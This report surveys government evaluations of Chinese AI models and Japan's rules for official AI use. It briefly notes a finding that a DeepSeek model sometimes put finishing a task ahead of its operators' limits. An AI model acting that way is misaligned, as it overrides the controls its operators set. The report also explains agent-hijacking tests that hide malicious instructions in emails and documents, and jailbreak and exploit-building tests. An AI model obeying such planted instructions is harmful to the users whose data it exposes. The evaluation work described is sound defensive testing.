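Axios quotes Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, who said CAISI had confirmed that Chinese models were easier to subvert and compared them to "Huawei on steroids". Western governments restricted Huawei's telecoms equipment largely for fear that Beijing could use it to spy on or disrupt their networks. The comparison fits DeepSeek's hosted service, which receives users' text in China. CAISI's three tests don't cover that service, so they provide little evidence of what the company does with that text.

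The House Select Committee on China covered both data and model behaviour in April, relying mostly on other people's research. Japan's February warnings covered only data. The PPC worked from DeepSeek's privacy policy and reported no tests of the model's behaviour.

For the travel agency in Kobe, the two governments' findings matter in different situations. If an employee pastes customers' passport numbers into DeepSeek's app, the PPC's notice covers what she most needs to know, and CAISI's 94% figure is irrelevant. If the agency downloads R1-0528 and uses it as an agent to answer booking emails, no data goes to DeepSeek, so the PPC's concern no longer applies. But a criminal could email the agency posing as a customer, and the agent might send him the passport numbers.

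## CAISI's later evaluations of Chinese models, December 2025 to July 2026

CAISI published evaluations of four more Chinese models between December 2025 and July 2026: Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It tested Kimi K3 jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All four trailed the best American models, and CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. But V4 Pro was usually cheaper than the closest American model, and GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried.

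| Model and developer | Published | Level compared with American models | Hijacking and safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 12 December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 in software and hacking | No results | Agrees with 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months older | No results | No results |
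| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, about 6 months older | Resists hijacking well; mixed on harmful requests | No results |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 23 July 2026 | Well below the newest models in hacking, the only subject tested | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks | No results |

The last column is odd because the AI Action Plan had specifically recommended the talking-points test. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick in August whether CAISI would run the test on future Chinese models. CAISI may have kept testing political content without publishing the results.

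### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it the same month on eight of the benchmarks it had used for DeepSeek. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Most of the scores fit that description. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56.2% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.8% for V3.1, and the two models tied on Cybench. An exception was CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, where the score rose from 36.7% to 50.5%.

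Kimi K2 Thinking also had the highest score of all seven models on SMT 2025, the Stanford mathematics test, with 93.1% against GPT-5's 91.8%. NIST's key findings do not include this result. The gap is less than one of the test's 58 problems, so the two models effectively tied, but matching OpenAI's flagship was still a good result for a model that anyone could download. Kimi K2 Thinking outscored gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks.

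Like DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking showed a political slant mostly in Chinese. In that language, it agreed with the party's talking points about as often as R1-0528 did. In English it agreed with 7% of them, and NIST found minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. The evaluation included no hijacking or jailbreaking results, so it did not show whether Kimi K2 Thinking's safeguards were as weak as those of DeepSeek's models.

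### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, again from downloaded weights. This time it used nine benchmarks in five fields and added harder tests. In PortBench, a private benchmark CAISI built, the model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version behaves like the old one. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles from an Arizona State University training platform. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI used a version whose tasks only a few outside parties may have seen.

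The table shows CAISI (2026)'s scores as percentages. It also includes GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested later.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 39 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (software) | 44 | 42 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74 | 75 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 |
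| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46 | No result | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 99 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 98 | 94 | 99 |

V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. But the mathematics tests could hardly separate strong models by then, since every mathematics score in the table is above 90%. The large differences are in hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench.

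DeepSeek's technical report had placed V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The cost comparison reversed CAISI's finding of the previous September. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI listed this among its key findings, which counts against the suspicion that it reports only what makes Chinese models look bad.

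The prices CAISI used help explain the range. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input for V4 Pro, more than twice the $0.75 OpenAI charged for GPT-5.4 mini. But DeepSeek charged less for input its servers had recently processed and stored (1.45 cents per million tokens, compared with OpenAI's 7.5 cents) and for output ($3.48, compared with $4.50). An agent that rereads its earlier work at every step benefits from the low price for stored input. Summarizing a new 100,000-token document in 1,000 tokens, however, would cost about 18 cents with V4 Pro and 8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

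CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so its figures leave out the money spent on failed attempts. It used DeepSeek's own prices for its hosted service, so the cost result applies to that service, while the capability results come from the downloaded weights.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI combined nine benchmarks into one number using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Students' raw marks on different exams aren't comparable, because one exam may be harder than another. The method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions.

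It uses the simplest version, in which each model has a single ability, θ, and each task a single difficulty, δ. The probability *p* that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The probability of success falls towards zero as the task gets harder and rises towards one as it gets easier.

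A model's odds of solving a task, *p* / (1 − *p*), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task.

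CAISI gave GPT-5.5 1,260 points and V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and V4 Pro's are about 1 to 14, which is a success rate of about 7%. On an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 88% of the time, so someone who uses the models for routine work might barely notice the difference.

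The factor of 14 applies to individual tasks. Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the models' average scores differ less. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro scored 32%, which is an odds ratio of about five.

CAISI converts points into months by finding when the best American models reached the Chinese model's level. For V4 Pro, that was the release of GPT-5. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. If American models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, 28 points equals about two weeks of progress. But that margin covers only chance variation in the results on these tests, and a different set of tests could change the estimate by months.

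### How the choice of tests affects the estimate

V4 Pro looked two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have dropped the tests on which V4 Pro did well. The benchmarks may still not be a fair sample of what people use models for.

CAISI's result also depends on its choice to weight the five fields equally. V4 Pro took three mathematics tests, on which it did very well, but only one abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, on which it did poorly. ARC-AGI-2 could therefore count for as much as all three mathematics tests together. Hacking also had a single test, and CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the test's tasks and estimated the rest of the score statistically. A company that wants a model for scientific calculations would have good reason to weight the fields differently.

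The gap was also wider on private tests. V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are public, and 16 points behind on the private PortBench. V4 Pro may have seen some of the public problems, or similar ones, in training. PortBench may also be harder, and harder tests separate models more. Private tests can't account for the whole gap, because V4 Pro was also 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public.

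A single ability score is also a simplification. V4 Pro was close to the frontier in mathematics but far from it in hacking, so "eight months behind", which averages the two, may not be accurate for either.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but gives the company's market value on 17 July, so CAISI probably published it after that. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in hacking it was similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts it about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

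These figures are not directly comparable with V4 Pro's eight-month lag. The GLM-5.2 report lists no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly. This omission may have made GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier than it would have on the earlier set of tests.

CAISI took some care not to understate the model's abilities. It used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check the configuration. On the mathematics tests, it also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

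The report's most favourable finding for Z.ai was that none of CAISI's hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI ran each model as an agent in a simulated office and hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using 31 attacks collected from public sources. For each combination of model, hiding place and malicious goal, it found the most effective attack and then measured how often that attack succeeded. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models differently in September, so the two results can't be used to calculate how much more secure GLM-5.2 is.

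A developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used an automated system that invents new ones and adapts them to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. This second test was small, with only one malicious goal and one place to hide the attack. On this evidence, GLM-5.2 would be a better choice than V4 Pro for a travel agency that wants an agent to answer its email, but a determined attacker could still succeed.

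GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were weaker, and their strength depended on how a request was phrased. CAISI sent the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so a criminal who used one might have got less help than from a plain request.

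CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The tasks had no openly malicious framing, and the model never refused. GLM-5.2 would probably decline a request for a program to break into a hospital's computers, but it would start work if the same person supplied a flawed browser and asked for an exploit that takes control of it. Security researchers have legitimate reasons to make such requests, so refusing every time would hinder their work, but a criminal can get the same help by not mentioning his purpose.

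GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were accurate, so some may have been wrong.

In its hijacking and safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' external filters on and the Chinese models without any, as they would run on a customer's own server. In its capability tests, it turned the American models' filters off so that refusals would not lower their scores. The American models' hacking scores are therefore higher than an ordinary customer could get. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might perform differently, especially on security.

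### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, when the testers could not yet download the weights. They write that the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of hacking tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how far a model can exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and earns credit for each step towards taking control, from making the program crash to running any code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the last step, which the leading American models reached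 on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The comparison depends heavily on how new the American models are. In the GLM-5.2 report, Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, so Kimi K3 was fairly close to models that CAISI had treated as strong competitors only weeks earlier. Scores differ slightly between the two reports (GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one and 24% in the other), but a few points would not change this conclusion.

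The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

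Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or attempting attacks in these tests, so a criminal would not need to remove its refusals first. The American models attempted the same tasks with their outside filters turned off, which the public cannot do. Kimi K3 may therefore be more useful to a criminal than the American models, even though it is weaker at hacking.

Kimi K3's overall score for hacking ability is much less certain than the other models' scores because the two institutes calculated it from ExploitBench alone, whose 41 tasks all concern flaws in one browser component. The other models' scores also draw on other kinds of hacking. Kimi K3's score excludes the results on The Last Ones, and this method would give too low a score to a model that is unusually bad at browser exploits but good at moving through a network. The institutes give the score a wider margin of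 error for this reason, but that cannot correct for testing only one kind of skill.

Kimi K3 looks slightly better in tests by the security company Irregular. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it as substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any of the tasks on one of Irregular's benchmarks. Closed models began solving some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed within months.

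It is unclear why Kimi K3 did so much worse in hacking than on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on answers from Anthropic's Claude, an accusation the White House had made. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would teach a model little about building exploits. This theory fits the scores, but the tests offer no direct evidence for it. Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot may instead have tuned the model to popular benchmarks at the expense of more general ability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, presents this as an impression.

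### Whether the gap is widening

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took CAISI's chart for V4 Pro as evidence that the American lead was growing. It contrasted the chart with an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, which showed a fairly constant gap. It also suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. In its own text, CAISI states only that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months, not that the gap is widening.

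Part of the disagreement depends on whether the gap is measured in points or in months. Suppose the best American models gain 300 points in one eight-month period and 460 in the next. A country that stays eight months behind will trail by 300 points at the end of the first period and 460 at the end of the second, so the lines on a chart move apart even though the lag is still eight months.

The lag in months depends on how it is defined, because new models come out at irregular intervals and rarely have identical scores. Suppose American models scored 780 in August and 860 in November, and a Chinese model scores 800 the following April. The lag is eight months if measured from the last American model the Chinese model beats, or five months if measured from the first that beats it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines. CAISI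 also fits such lines, but only to models that beat every earlier model from the same country. There are few of these, so one new release can change the slope.

Published estimates differ, but they measure different things:

| Source | What it compares | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
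| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, calculated the long-run average of seven months since 2023. That is close to CAISI's eight, which suggests that CAISI's private tests did not produce an extreme result.

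UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) provides the best evidence that the gap has narrowed. The study compares open-weight models with closed ones regardless of country, but its two current open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, are Chinese, and the closed models they matched are American. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 hacking tasks, ranging from some suitable for a data analyst to others that require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier.

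UK AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a hacking simulation. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than another American model that was seven months older. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations. A model may also stop partway because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

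In the same study, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times, which would make up for some of its lower reliability. UK AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so its own costs may have differed.

UK AISI does not necessarily expect the narrower gap to last. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured, and GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. Kimi K3's results support this view, since it improved on GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the newest American models. The lag also looks shortest just after a Chinese release and grows until the next one, so two measurements a few months apart are poor evidence of a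 trend.

Some commentators put the gap much lower. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford University's annual AI Index found in April that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%. Business Today (2026) quotes the index's statement that the gap had "effectively closed". The 2.7% figure comes from a public leaderboard and can't be converted into months. It is also compatible with CAISI's results, since two models that score almost the same on easy requests can differ greatly on hard ones.

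The estimates put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind. They give little support to the claim that the lag in months is growing, and UK AISI's figures for hacking suggest that it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. A lag of this size may matter less than price to a company that wants to summarise documents, but it gives people who defend computer networks roughly that long to prepare before anyone can download the abilities that only closed models have now.

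### Evaluations after July 2026

CAISI seems to have published no evaluation of another Chinese model after Kimi K3, at least up to late November. The newest evaluation then listed on NIST's page for the renamed centre was still GLM-5.2. The list is incomplete, since it omits Kimi K3, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) also reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The two institutes updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August but still called the results preliminary. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights, which would allow the fuller tests that UK AISI had planned.

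Chinese developers publish little that could replace these tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine of those had results published at or before launch. Z.ai, for instance, had published no results on hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so CAISI's favourable findings provided information that the company had not. The companies may have run other tests privately.

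Fangcun AI, a Chinese AI safety company, assessed a later DeepSeek model, version 4.1. It found the model substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models and close to the leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. The company also found cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of the limits its operators had set. The Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and its article gives no scores, so the claim of improvement needs an independent check, which anyone with the weights could carry out.

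## Japan's rules for government AI and its reliance on US models, May 2025 to December 2026

While CAISI tested Chinese models, Japan wrote standing rules for its ministries. A May 2025 guideline covers how they buy and use generative AI from any country. The rules make it hard for officials to use a Chinese company's hosted service, but they do not stop ministries from running a Chinese model's weights on a server in Japan. The government also built Gennai (sometimes spelled Genai), an AI platform for about 180,000 officials. Its chat tool runs on models from two American companies.

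### Who decides under the May 2025 guideline

The Digital Agency drew up *The Guideline for Japanese Governments’ Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* with the economy and communications ministries, according to the document itself. The executive board of the Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society approved it on 27 May 2025. The guideline replaced the common rules on ChatGPT and applies in full to systems that ministries buy or use from April 2026.

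Under the Digital Agency's guideline, each ministry assesses the risks of its own AI systems, and no central body licenses them. Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, normally a senior official who already runs its digital work. The team that wants a system assesses the risks with this officer, who makes the final decision on whether the use is high-risk. If the use is likely to be high-risk, the ministry must report the project and its safety measures to an advisory board of experts and officials. J-AISI helps run the board. The board can request a report on any project and recommend changes, but the guideline gives it no veto. A Digital Agency summary presents the board as a way to help ministries carry out riskier projects safely.

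The officer's decision starts from a form with four questions:

- Who will use the system: the public, several ministries or one ministry?
- Could a mistake cause serious harm, for example to someone's rights, health or property?
- Will the system store or learn from confidential or personal information?
- Will an official check the output before anyone relies on it?

A ministry chatbot that answers the public's questions about disability benefits would probably count as high-risk, because a wrong answer could cost someone a payment and nobody would check each reply. A tool that shortens meeting minutes for an official who attended the meeting probably would not. Running either system on DeepSeek instead of Claude would not change its classification, because the form has no question about where the developer is based.

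Elsewhere, the guideline says ministries should consider the risk that a model departs from political neutrality, or that its output harms the national interest because it takes too little account of language, culture and history. A reply that called the Senkaku Islands Chinese would fit both descriptions. But the guideline doesn't limit how often a model may give such replies, and an American model could create the same risks.

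The guideline also helps ministries identify the model behind a product when customers can't see it. One of the basic requirements in its 29-item procurement checklist is that the supplier can identify the language model it uses, including the version. A ministry buying a document assistant can therefore find out whether it runs on DeepSeek, though the checklist leaves the ministry to decide whether that matters.

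DeepSeek is the only Chinese company named in the main rules. Officials must take the February 2025 notice on the company into account and seek advice from the government's cybersecurity centre, even if they plan to use a free service. According to the guideline, data on servers abroad is subject to local law, and local authorities may censor or seize it. Because this reasoning is about where the servers are, it would also apply to an American service that runs in the United States.

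The guideline excludes systems that handle state secrets or sensitive national-security information, so it may not apply to the defence official with the patrol-boat memo. It also provides little information about how Japan chooses AI for its most sensitive work.

### The June 2026 revision

The council's executive board approved a new version on 12 June 2026, and most of it took effect on 1 September. CADE's *Japan updates government guidelines for generative AI procurement and use* describes the changes as stronger oversight, which is true of AI agents. The new version puts agents, which the first left for later, under the chief AI officers and the advisory board, but it gives few detailed rules for building them.

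In its revised guideline, the Digital Agency dropped the question about confidential and personal information from the risk form and kept the other three. Other parts of the guideline still cover that information, for instance through limits on access, but it no longer affects whether a project counts as high-risk. An assistant that sends email replies without an official's approval counts as high-risk, even if only one ministry uses it and the subject is unimportant.

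The revision also lists defences against "indirect prompt injection", the technique behind agent hijacking, which CAISI found to be a weakness in DeepSeek's agents. These defences come from guidance by the communications ministry. A developer can train the model to resist malicious instructions. The organisation running the agent can check emails and other outside material before the model reads them, check the output, and limit which files and tools the agent can reach. The guideline recommends combining several defences because no single one can rule out an attack.

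Ministries must now collect information about a model's design and main performance results. They should also try, within reason, to learn what data the developer trained it on. A supplier using DeepSeek's weights could find the design and performance information in published papers but would struggle to describe the training data, because DeepSeek discloses little about it.

### What the AI law can do about a foreign service

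Japan's parliament passed the country's first general AI law on 28 May 2025, the day after the guideline. The Act on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies is mainly meant to encourage AI development and use. It gives the government no power to ban a model, fine its developer or require a licence.

Two articles matter for a service such as DeepSeek. Article 7 requires businesses that provide or use AI to cooperate with government measures, and it does not limit this duty to Japanese companies. Article 16 requires the government to study cases in which improper development or use of AI has violated people's rights, and the government can then give businesses guidance, advice and information.

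For instance, if a chatbot run from Hangzhou repeatedly invented criminal records for Japanese citizens, the government could investigate, ask the company to correct the problem and warn the public, but the act sets no penalty for ignoring the request. The PPC could intervene because the case involves personal data, but it could not intervene over a chatbot's slanted account of the Senkaku dispute.

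The act also required the government to adopt a basic plan for AI, and the cabinet adopted one in December 2025. The plan has affected officials' choice of models more than the act's powers over companies have.

### How certification can exclude Chinese products

Japan can keep a supplier out of government without passing a law against it. In December 2018, ministries agreed to consider security risks in the supply chain when buying IT equipment and to consult the government's cybersecurity centre. The agreement named no country or company, but the press at the time widely understood it as a way to exclude the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Under the AI guideline, officials are to follow the spirit of this agreement when they consider services such as DeepSeek's.

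The government certifies cloud services through a scheme called ISMAP. A cloud company applies, an approved auditor checks its security controls, and the government adds the service to a list if it meets the standard. Applicants must also provide information that helps ministries judge whether foreign law could expose their data. A ministry processing confidential information in the cloud normally has to choose a service from the list.

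To be certified, DeepSeek would have to let an auditor examine its operations and explain how Chinese law affects its customers' data. If it never applied, ministries could not normally use its service for confidential work, and the government would not have to declare the company dangerous. The scheme also excludes Japanese start-ups that cannot afford an audit, so the lack of a certificate is not evidence that a service is unsafe.

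However, certification covers the service and not necessarily the model. According to a footnote in the Digital Agency's revised guideline, a cloud company can register the platform on which it runs AI models. It then does not have to include each model in its application, and the models do not need their own certificates. A registered cloud company could therefore run DeepSeek's weights in Osaka without breaking the certification rule, but the model would still have its political slant and weak resistance to hijacking.

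| How a ministry might use a Chinese model | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Normally no confidential information; permission for other work; advice from the cybersecurity office |
| Chinese weights on a cloud platform in Japan | A certified platform if the information is confidential; no certificate for the model; the ordinary risk check |
| Chinese weights on the ministry's own server | No cloud certificate; the ordinary risk check, and probably advice from the cybersecurity office |
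| A Japanese product built on Chinese weights | The supplier must identify the language model; the ordinary risk check |

Press reports in 2026 said that local governments would have to buy only certified IT equipment and cloud services. This duty is separate from the AI guideline, which only encourages local governments to consult it where necessary. If the local rule works like ISMAP, it would stop a city from sending residents' records to an uncertified Chinese service but would not cover the model itself. A certificate for equipment such as routers and cameras would not cover a file of model weights either.

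The gap could matter because the Digital Agency has published part of Gennai's software for cities and companies to use. The published part doesn't include a language model, so each city has to supply one. A city could connect the software to Alibaba's Qwen on a certified Japanese cloud, and its staff might see only the city's name on the screen.

### What Gennai offers

Gennai began as a trial inside the Digital Agency in May 2025. In December, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered that more than 100,000 officials should have access from May 2026. The Digital Agency went further and opened a large-scale trial to about 180,000, though regular users could be far fewer.

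Officials can use Gennai to draft letters, search past answers in parliament, research laws and sort thousands of public comments. The Digital Agency (2026) listed three models for Gennai's general chat tool in November 2025: Amazon's Nova Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By March 2026, Sonnet 4.6 had replaced Sonnet 4.5, according to Digital Agency slides from September, and all three choices were still American. PLaMo, made by the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, was the only Japanese model already in general use. It has translated documents on Gennai since December 2025.

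The wider Government Cloud, on which ministries can build their own systems, offers a greater variety of models. In October 2025, the Digital Agency (2025) gave as examples Claude, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and gpt-oss, Meta's Llama, and models from the Canadian company Cohere. None of these is Chinese, but the list is not complete.

Gennai's stated selection policy does not explain why it has no Chinese models. According to the September slides, the agency selects models for performance, whether they are Japanese or foreign, and performance includes accuracy, safety, reliability and suitability for government work. Nova Lite is a small, inexpensive model, and the best Chinese open-weight models would probably beat it on many capability tests. The slides give no reason for leaving them out, but the agency may have doubted their safety, or it may have started with models that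 its main cloud supplier, Amazon, already offered.

Gennai protects data much better than a public chatbot does. Officials may enter information up to the middle of the government's three confidentiality levels, if their ministry allows it. The models process the text in Japan, and the contracts forbid training on officials' questions and answers. An official could therefore use Claude on Gennai for a confidential draft that she could not paste into DeepSeek's app or the public version of Claude.

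Keeping the servers in Japan does not remove every foreign legal risk. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows American authorities to order American cloud companies to hand over data they control abroad. The Digital Agency's contracts for the Government Cloud are governed by Japanese law, and the agency controls access to the keys that encrypt stored data. These measures help, but a document must be decrypted before a model can summarise it. The guideline's warning about foreign law mentions only servers outside Japan, so it gives officials little help in judging this risk.

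### The search for Japanese alternatives

The government does not want to depend on American suppliers indefinitely. The second version of its AI plan, from July 2026, describes Gennai as an example of "AI sovereignty", which means being able to choose and run AI without relying too heavily on particular companies or models. The government's digital policy plan also covers overreliance on particular countries, and calls for government AI to have substitutes available and to keep working if a supplier fails or leaves the market.

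One option is to buy Japanese models. The Digital Agency invited domestic developers to offer models in December 2025 and chose five companies in March 2026, according to its *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026). It signed contracts with them in May.

| Company | Model on trial |
|---|---|
| NTT Data | tsuzumi 2 |
| SoftBank | Sarashina3 mini |
| NEC | cotomi v3 |
| Fujitsu | Takane 32B |
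| Preferred Networks | PLaMo 2.0 Prime |

Some ministries are trying the Japanese models until March 2027. The Digital Agency planned to publish a summary of the results in the winter and to open a competition in November for models it would pay for from April 2027. Part of the trial also uses a Japanese cloud instead of the American one. The agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* announces tests on a Japanese platform, and eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) reports that three of the Japanese models would run on SAKURA Cloud so that the agency could compare their answers with those of the American models.

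This comparison could be fairer on political content than CAISI's one-sided test. Under the digital policy plan, the agency is to check all the models it tries, Japanese and foreign, for leanings towards particular values. But if Gennai continues to exclude Chinese models, its results will not help a Japanese company decide whether to use DeepSeek.

A preference for domestic products may also conflict with choosing the best model. Officials familiar with Claude may find a smaller Japanese model slow or inaccurate on difficult legal questions, though it might write better official Japanese. The trial can measure these differences. If the Japanese models do badly, the agency will have to decide how much quality to give up for independence.

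### Japanese models built on Chinese weights

A "Japanese model" can be one that a Japanese company trained from scratch, or a foreign model that it trained further. Fujitsu, for example, developed Takane with Cohere of Canada. The best-known case involving China is Rakuten AI 3.0, from the online retailer Rakuten.

Rakuten developed the model in GENIAC, a programme of Japan's economy ministry and its technology development agency, NEDO. Rakuten (2025) announced its selection in July 2025 and said that GENIAC mainly supports developers' computing needs. In December, Rakuten (2025) described the model as Japan's largest high-performance AI model and reported top scores on Japanese-language tests. Rakuten (2026) released it on 17 March.

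People who examined the files soon suspected that Rakuten's model was based on DeepSeek-V3. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the configuration file contained the label "deepseek_v3" and that the model's size and the length of text it could handle matched DeepSeek-V3's. Rakuten had mentioned the work of the open-source community without naming a base model.

Rakuten could have copied DeepSeek's published design and trained new weights from scratch, so the label alone does not prove that it used DeepSeek's weights. But for a model of that size, this would cost far more than adapting an existing one. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, also reports that Rakuten added a file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright after criticism, which makes adaptation much more likely. KOCPC is openly hostile to Rakuten and accuses it of disguising the model's origin, but anyone can check for the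 file in the public download.

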